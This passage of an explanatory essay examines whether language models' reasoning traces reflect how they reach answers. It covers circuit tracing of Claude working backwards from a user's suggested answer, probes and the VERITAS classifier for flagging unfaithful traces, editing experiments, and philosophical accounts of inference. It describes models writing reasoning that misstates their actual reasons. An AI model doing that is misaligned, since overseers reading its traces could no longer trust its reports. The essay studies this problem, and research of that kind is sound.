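In another example, Claude wrote its reasoning before the answer. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. Tracing showed that features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4/5 = 0.8, which Claude wrote down as the cosine. (In radians the cosine is about 0.755, so the product should be about 3.78.) Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the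 suggested answer, Claude's working changed to reach the new one.

They ran the same test on the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate. Tracing showed Claude taking the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. A reader might find both traces equally plausible. Editing the text might not distinguish them either, because the final multiplication in the first trace could depend on the written 0.8 even though Claude had chosen that number to fit the answer.

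These examples are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it showed only a small fraction of what the model did. They also had a clear idea of what they might find in these examples. The method did not explain why Claude attended to the suggested answer.

### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

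Circuit tracing takes too much work to use on thousands of traces, so other researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to flag suspicious ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used the hint test on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed traces that contained keywords about the hint, then looked for cases where the hint had changed the answer. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of this kind higher than a randomly chosen other case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

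Before the model had written anything, the probes scored 65% to 82% at predicting whether the hint would change its answer. The researchers then took only the cases where the model chose the hinted option, and compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the full trace, at predicting whether the model would have chosen that option without the hint. Probes applied before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

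GPT-5-nano is a small, inexpensive model, so a stronger reader might close the gap. The probe could also be using a shortcut on the narrower task. If a model is usually right without hints, a hint that matches its own choice will usually be correct, and one that changes its choice will often be wrong. A probe could then separate the two groups by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct, rather than whether it reasoned backwards from the hint. Such a probe would still be useful for flagging traces, but its success would reveal less about the reasoning.

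VERITAS, from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follows activations through the whole trace. For each layer, it estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to write later. It finds the words that best distinguish faithful traces from unfaithful ones, then measures how strongly a new trace's activations point towards them in each layer and each fifth of the trace. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a verdict. The table gives its balanced accuracy with activations from Qwen3-4B, next to a judge with 7 billion parameters and an ordinary probe on the end of the trace:

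| Traces | Judge | Ordinary probe | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (answers that followed a wrong hint) | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| Biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

VERITAS had the highest score in every row, but models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote many of the traces, and the team recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B as it processed the text. For those traces, the activations can't show how the model that wrote the trace reached its answer.

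The labels have a similar weakness. In BonaFide, every answer followed the hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges this, so a careful reader could in principle assign the labels from the text. In the other four sets, expert annotators assigned the labels. The results suggest that activations help a small model assess a trace better than it can by writing a verdict. The study did not include a strong reader, so we don't know whether activations would help more than one would.

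### Information that the model does not use

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. For example, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma at the end of traces that never mentioned the hint. Accuracy was also high when the model had rejected the hint, so the activations held information about which option the hint favoured whether or not the model followed it.

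A failed probe does not show that the model has lost the information. In one of Qwen's layers, the probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 95% at the end. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so Qwen could attend to it at any point.

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this by finding the direction $d$ in the activations $h$ that makes the model more likely to write the correct answer, and subtracting it:

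$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

For one 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task, this change switched 55% of answers between right and wrong. But the experiment used only 20 problems, and the figure comes from the setting of $\alpha$ that had the largest effect. The change multiplies the component along $d$ by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ removes the component, while $\alpha = 10$, the highest setting, reverses it and makes it nine times as large. A reversal that large can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on $d$.

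Changing the written steps can also alter the process the evaluator wants to measure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the trace contains 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641. Across five kinds of step, the model's next result reflected such changes only 39.3% of the time on average, which suggests that the model often did not use the written number.

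They then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. For the second addition, the model followed the change 21.1% of the time when it could adjust its attention freely, and 73.3% of the time when they forced it to use attention patterns from unedited problems. Forcing it to use patterns from other edited problems gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself produce the rise. The model had apparently responded to the edit by attending to different tokens, perhaps the original 511 a few tokens earlier.

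The effect was smaller for most other steps, and the experiment covers one simple task. But the result makes the editing tests in the previous section harder to interpret, because a model that recovers from a planted mistake may still depend heavily on its written steps when nobody has edited them.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether requests were safe, then tracked the model's activations along a "safety" direction. The errors shifted the activations for many steps on hard cases, but only slightly and briefly on easy ones. However, the paper defined hard cases as those where inserted errors made the answers worse, so it is less surprising that the internal change lasted in those cases.

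### Later steps as checks

Later steps can also correct a confident mistake. One of R1's MMLU questions asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. If R1 had stopped when the probe reached 90% confidence, it would have given the wrong answer.

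The results on stopping early support the same conclusion. When accuracy falls to 97% of its original level, the omitted text had contributed a net three of every hundred correct answers. Most of that text may have had no effect on the answers.

Li, Yang and colleagues are more critical of late steps. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, they checked at each step whether the model's activations favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were what the team calls confabulated steps, where the internal signal barely changed while the text went on. They also report that the model's internal answer never changed during these steps, but that follows almost directly from how they selected the steps.

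Their experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing confabulated steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random one, but this result is less persuasive because a random cut may come before the model has found its answer. Both results are also averages, so they don't rule out checks that occasionally catch an error. If one check in 200 catches an error, removing them all would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

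### Moving a probe to a new task

R1's probe, trained on MMLU, predicted the final answer 68% of the time on GPQA, compared with 88% on MMLU. GPT-OSS's probe did so only 51% of the time on GPQA. A probe that transfers badly makes a model seem to settle on its answer later than it does, which could exaggerate the difference between easy and hard questions. Poor transfer can't explain all of that difference for R1, because forced answers, which require no training, showed almost the same one. The problem is more serious for GPT-OSS, whose probe was also overconfident on GPQA and would therefore be riskier to use for stopping early.

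VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when a classifier trained on one question set was tested on another. With Qwen, balanced accuracy averaged about 0.72 on those sets, so it would fall to about 0.64. Guessing scores 0.5, so this drop would remove more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested their probes only on multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, and they leave open whether the probes would detect subtler influences.

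### Evidence that a trace and a computation match

Suppose the bakery model writes 36 − 10 = 26 and then 26 + 4 = 30. A useful first check is the order in which these numbers appear in the model's activations. If the model needs the written calculation, a probe should detect 26 by the time the model writes it, and 30 only afterwards. Detecting 30 before the trace begins would suggest that the model could have answered without those steps, though it might still use them to check its answer.

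An intervention would provide stronger evidence. If an evaluator replaces the internal representation of 26 with that of 24, the model should then write 28. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test by asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude's activations represented Texas before it answered "Austin", and when the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The experiment verified an intermediate step that Claude had not written down, but the same method could verify a written one.

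The evaluator would also have to rule out other routes to the answer. Changing a hint should make no difference, as with the square root of 0.64. Hiding the original numbers should also make no difference once the model has calculated the 26. The results should hold for new numbers and different wordings that the evaluator chose in advance. Because editing the text can change how the model works, some tests should instead alter activations in the middle layers, where Kang and colleagues found that the model was more likely to follow a change.

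None of these studies meets all of these conditions for a long trace. Chen, Plaat and van Stein transferred features from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features evidently contained information useful to the larger model, but the experiment did not test whether that information was the calculation in the written steps.

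## Judging whether a trace shows that a model is rational

If an evaluator established that the bakery model really used the 26 it wrote to reach 30, that would show how the model solved one problem. Whether it would also be evidence that the model is rational depends on what rationality requires. Rationality could require that a thinker's beliefs fit together, that the thinker responds correctly to evidence, or that it draws a conclusion because it takes the premises to support it.

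### Beliefs that fit together

A trace can show that a model is incoherent if the model asserts something on one line and denies it on another without withdrawing either statement. A trace with no contradictions can't establish that the model is coherent, because the model may still contradict itself across separate conversations, as the models that forecast stock returns did.

Coherence is also a relation among beliefs, so it applies to a trace only if the sentences express beliefs. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, such as that the bakery has 30 rolls. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A trace looks like such a log because it already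 consists of sentences. It can also distinguish between attitudes, since "suppose there are 4 trays" and "there are 4 trays" express different attitudes to the same proposition. Methods that only detect which concepts are active in a network identify neither the attitude nor the proposition. As Chalmers points out, finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* would not reveal whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

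Chalmers regards traces as only partial evidence, because they often misstate the reasons for an answer and probably omit important attitudes. If a model normally answers directly, asking it to write out its thoughts would not help, because that text plays no part in how the model usually works.

He avoids the question of whether models have minds by defining the attitudes so broadly that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This makes it easier to justify talking about a model's goals, but having such attitudes is then very weak evidence of rationality.

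Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a stricter standard from other philosophers, under which an internal state counts as a belief only if it tracks the truth, is consistent with the model's other beliefs, can be read by the same method across different topics, and guides what the model writes. A sentence in a trace can't show that any internal state meets these conditions, and probes have not shown this either. Probes trained to detect whether a model represented statements as true did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

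### Responding to the evidence

Someone can have perfectly coherent beliefs and ignore the evidence, like the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, treat responding correctly to evidence as essential to thought, and argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it does not respond correctly to its evidence, and so is not rational.
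2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid. If ChatGPT did think, it would be irrational according to the first premise and rational according to the second, and it can't be both.

As Millière and Buckner explain it, the case for the first premise is that all of ChatGPT's evidence is about language, such as how probable the word "bananas" is in a given context. Such evidence wouldn't support conclusions about actual bananas, so a model that drew them would be reasoning badly. The argument doesn't rule out that ChatGPT thinks about words.

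One reply is that a model's internal states can be about the world too. Developers train models on people's ratings of their responses, which favours states that help a model get its facts right. Millière and Buckner discuss the view that this selection gives the states the function of representing those facts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. If models do represent the world, the first premise needs a different defence.

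The second premise also needs care. Being rational by nature can't require always responding correctly, since people are subject to belief bias. If it requires responding correctly often enough, then experiments can partly settle whether a model qualifies.

A trace can't settle the dispute over the first premise, because both sides can accept the same text. For example, when Filbry and colleagues' models applied Bayes' rule, their traces looked like correct responses to evidence about proteins. But a defender of Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the models had evidence only about which symbols tend to follow which, and nothing in the traces would refute this.

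Traces are more useful to someone who accepts that models have evidence about the world. That reader can check which facts the model cited and whether they support the answer, though not whether the model had other reasons. The hint test can expose other reasons, but following a hint isn't always irrational. A Stanford professor's opinion is some evidence about a chemistry question, and a sensible person who was unsure might adopt it. If a model does the same but presents a different argument as its reason, its fault is misreporting the reason. A low score on the hint test is therefore evidence that a model reports its reasons poorly, and only sometimes that it responds poorly to evidence.

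### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) takes a more demanding view of what it is to infer something. It starts with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet and concludes that the streets are wet. This is an inference only if the earlier thoughts do more than cause the later one. For example, whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, this may cause him to think that there is much suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

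Boghossian's explanation is that the man doesn't take his first thought to support his second. The *taking condition* requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This would explain why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Without the proof, they can't see that the axioms support it.

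A language model that has memorised the theorem could still write the axioms, then "therefore", then the theorem. It might write "therefore" only because the word is common at that point in a proof. To show that the model meets the taking condition, an evaluator would need evidence that it represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, and that this representation causes it to write the conclusion. The word "therefore" is weak evidence that the model has the representation, and no evidence that the representation causes anything. A better test would find the representation in the activations, suppress it and check whether the model stops drawing the conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced Texas with California, but they changed a premise rather than the model's representation of what the premise supports.

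Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, also distinguishes an argument, a set of propositions, from an inference, a movement of thought. By this definition, a trace is at most a record of an argument. But he excludes machines because he is interested in the kind of inference for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers, builders or users. A model whose traces passed every check would still fail this requirement, so the requirement gives an evaluator no reason to examine traces.

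Some philosophers reject the taking condition even for people. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that children seem to reason without having the concept of support. The condition also seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler is guilty. If she must already believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion, she presumably inferred that belief from a general principle about fingerprints. That inference would require another belief about support, and so on.

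Boghossian answers that the most basic cases of taking rest on intuition, which needs no further inference. McHugh and Way accept that intuitions might stop this regress, but doubt that an intuition could explain how the thinker gets from the premises to the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we can understand inference without the condition. If these critics are right, a model could infer without taking its premises to support its conclusion.

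### Rules that apply to any subject

Millière and Buckner describe less demanding accounts, based on the kind of process that leads from one representation to the next. Continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule that takes "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" works whatever A and B are about. On some accounts, a process is inference only if it applies a logical rule of this kind to sentence-like representations. The most inclusive accounts allow other general procedures, so that they can cover animals.

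A trace can't show which kind of process produced it. The argument about rain and wet streets is so familiar that a model could write it from memory. It is more informative to test the model on arguments with the same logic but a different subject, as in the tests of belief bias, and examining the network itself can reveal still more.

Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to follow chains of assignments such as *a* = 7, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*. The network first relied on shortcuts tied to particular content but eventually learned a general procedure for tracing a variable back to its value. Interventions on its activations confirmed that it used this procedure. Models trained on ordinary text also seem to form a general circuit for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it. Millière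 and Buckner conclude that the evidence increasingly suggests that language models can, at least in principle, reason in this less demanding sense. They consider the case tenuous if reasoning requires beliefs and a thinker who endorses the inference.

### Whether to call a trace thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, and they think the word "thoughts" encourages this reading. They accept that traces often improve answers, and they set aside the question of whether a trace resembles human reasoning.

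One of their examples is DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", in which a model seemed to have a sudden insight. A person may say "aha" because something has changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such state, and that its next step differs only because it has one more token to read. Writing "aha" is therefore not itself an insight, but the model's computation could have changed before it wrote the word. Boppana and colleagues found some sign of this in R1, which wrote such phrases less often when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

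Kambhampati and colleagues also report studies in which smaller models gave more accurate answers when trained on R1's long, meandering traces than when trained on traces that people found easy to follow. People rated R1's traces lowest for interpretability. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to make traces readable.

Their most practical point is that traces create false confidence. In another study by the group, people judged answers that they couldn't check themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was correct, so they accepted more wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend verifying the solution instead. This is good advice where a verifier exists, but many questions people ask have none.

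In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend using the word "reasoning" for what models do. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. A model that imitates how a person works through a problem can read what it has written, correct it and reach a conclusion that is new to it. On their view, this simulation is a form of reasoning even if the model doesn't understand the concepts involved. They point out that most people don't reason like Aristotle or Newton either. They also compare the simulation to the way children learn to reason by imitating others, and to people who know how to do something but can't state the principles.

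Much of this follows from the definition. If solving problems were enough to count as reasoning, a model that solved one maze after writing out a search of a different one would be reasoning too. Kempt and Lavie consider it important that a model learns from its own output, so they could reply that this model did not. But then they would need evidence that other models do use their steps as written. They also describe training on human rankings as encouraging logically sound paths to an answer, whereas DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero did not depend on whether the path was sound. They admit that simulated reasoning is brittle, because it lacks common sense and one wrong step can carry through to the answer.

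The two positions are compatible, because a model could solve problems by a process that counts as reasoning and still write traces that describe that process poorly.

### The trace as external memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how a trace could be essential to an answer without describing how the model reached it. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds. Between memory losses, the person can read the board and add one word. They must write down whatever they will need later, but they can leave out the thinking behind it and use private abbreviations.

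A language model works in a similar way. Let $S_k$ be the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ the computation that produces the next token. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ adds the token to the end. Models store some earlier calculations to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text. The text is therefore the only lasting memory. Levy and colleagues call it a state, meaning the information a process needs in order to continue. A state does not have to record how the process got there.

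They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the next is

$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

A program that writes only the sequence needs all five earlier numbers to compute 42, but a reader can't see the multiplications. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This program would work just as well, but a reader who took its numbers at face value would misunderstand all of them.

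These examples show what is possible, not what language models usually do. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording traces made almost no difference, which counts against a private code that depends on exact wording, at least in the 2023 model they tested. A trace that serves as memory can also be accurate. If the bakery model writes 26 because it has calculated 26 and will need it later, the line stores the result and reports it accurately.

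Levy and colleagues also see a possible conflict between the two uses. The text that helps a model most may be compressed or hard for people to follow, while a good explanation must describe the computation as well as support it. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced R1's performance, which may be a small example of this conflict.

### How well readers identify the steps that matter

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps of a trace depend on which earlier ones. They used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 GSM8K problems. To find the dependencies, they deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again with randomness switched off. A language model then rated the new sentence's similarity to the original from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating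 of 2 or less as a dependency and 8 or more as no dependency.

In one study, researchers gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which the target depended on. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without that sentence. People identified the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. Education, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

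Agreement among the participants was not a reliable guide either. In 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

One question shows what the test measures. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious choice. The model could still get the 60 metres from the question without the restatement, but without the "Hmm" sentence it began to consider what it should find first.

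Someone who chose the restatement would have understood the argument but failed to predict what the model would write next, so the test doesn't show that people can't follow the reasoning. Changing a sentence also may not change the result. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" made the model multiply 16 by 0.25 instead of dividing it by 4, and both methods give 4.

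The problems were also easy. The models solved every one, and models tend to depend less on individual steps when a problem is easy. Readers might do better with traces for harder problems. They did better with R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen's (20.9%, below chance). The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that someone can work out a model's process by reading its trace, since people scored close to chance even with a hint and a financial bonus.

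### The comparison with people

People also misreport their reasons. Kambhampati and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, write that the explanations people give afterwards may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. Such explanations are often meant to teach or persuade.

A trace that misstates a model's reasons doesn't show that the model can't reason, because describing a process is a different ability from carrying it out. A teacher might give an essay a higher mark because it is neatly written, and sincerely say that she gave it for the quality of the argument. She is wrong about her reasons, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she can't reason.

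Errors don't rule out reasoning. Millière and Buckner point out that people find a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, easier when it involves catching underage drinkers than when it uses letters and numbers. Language models show similar effects. On such tasks, they also tend to be less confident about problems that take people longer to solve.

Claude's account of carrying the 1, written after it had answered, closely resembles the teacher's explanation, but a trace written before the answer is more like notes someone makes while working. Millière and Buckner observe that when a person writes out a proof, each line is an important input to the next, but this is not always true of a model's trace.

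If people are unreliable about their own reasons, a model's resemblance to people also gives no reason to trust its trace as evidence of how it reached its answer. A school that suspected a teacher of giving higher marks for neat handwriting would learn little by asking her. It could instead have the essays typed and ask her to mark them again. An evaluator can test a model in a similar way by removing a hint and asking the same question again.
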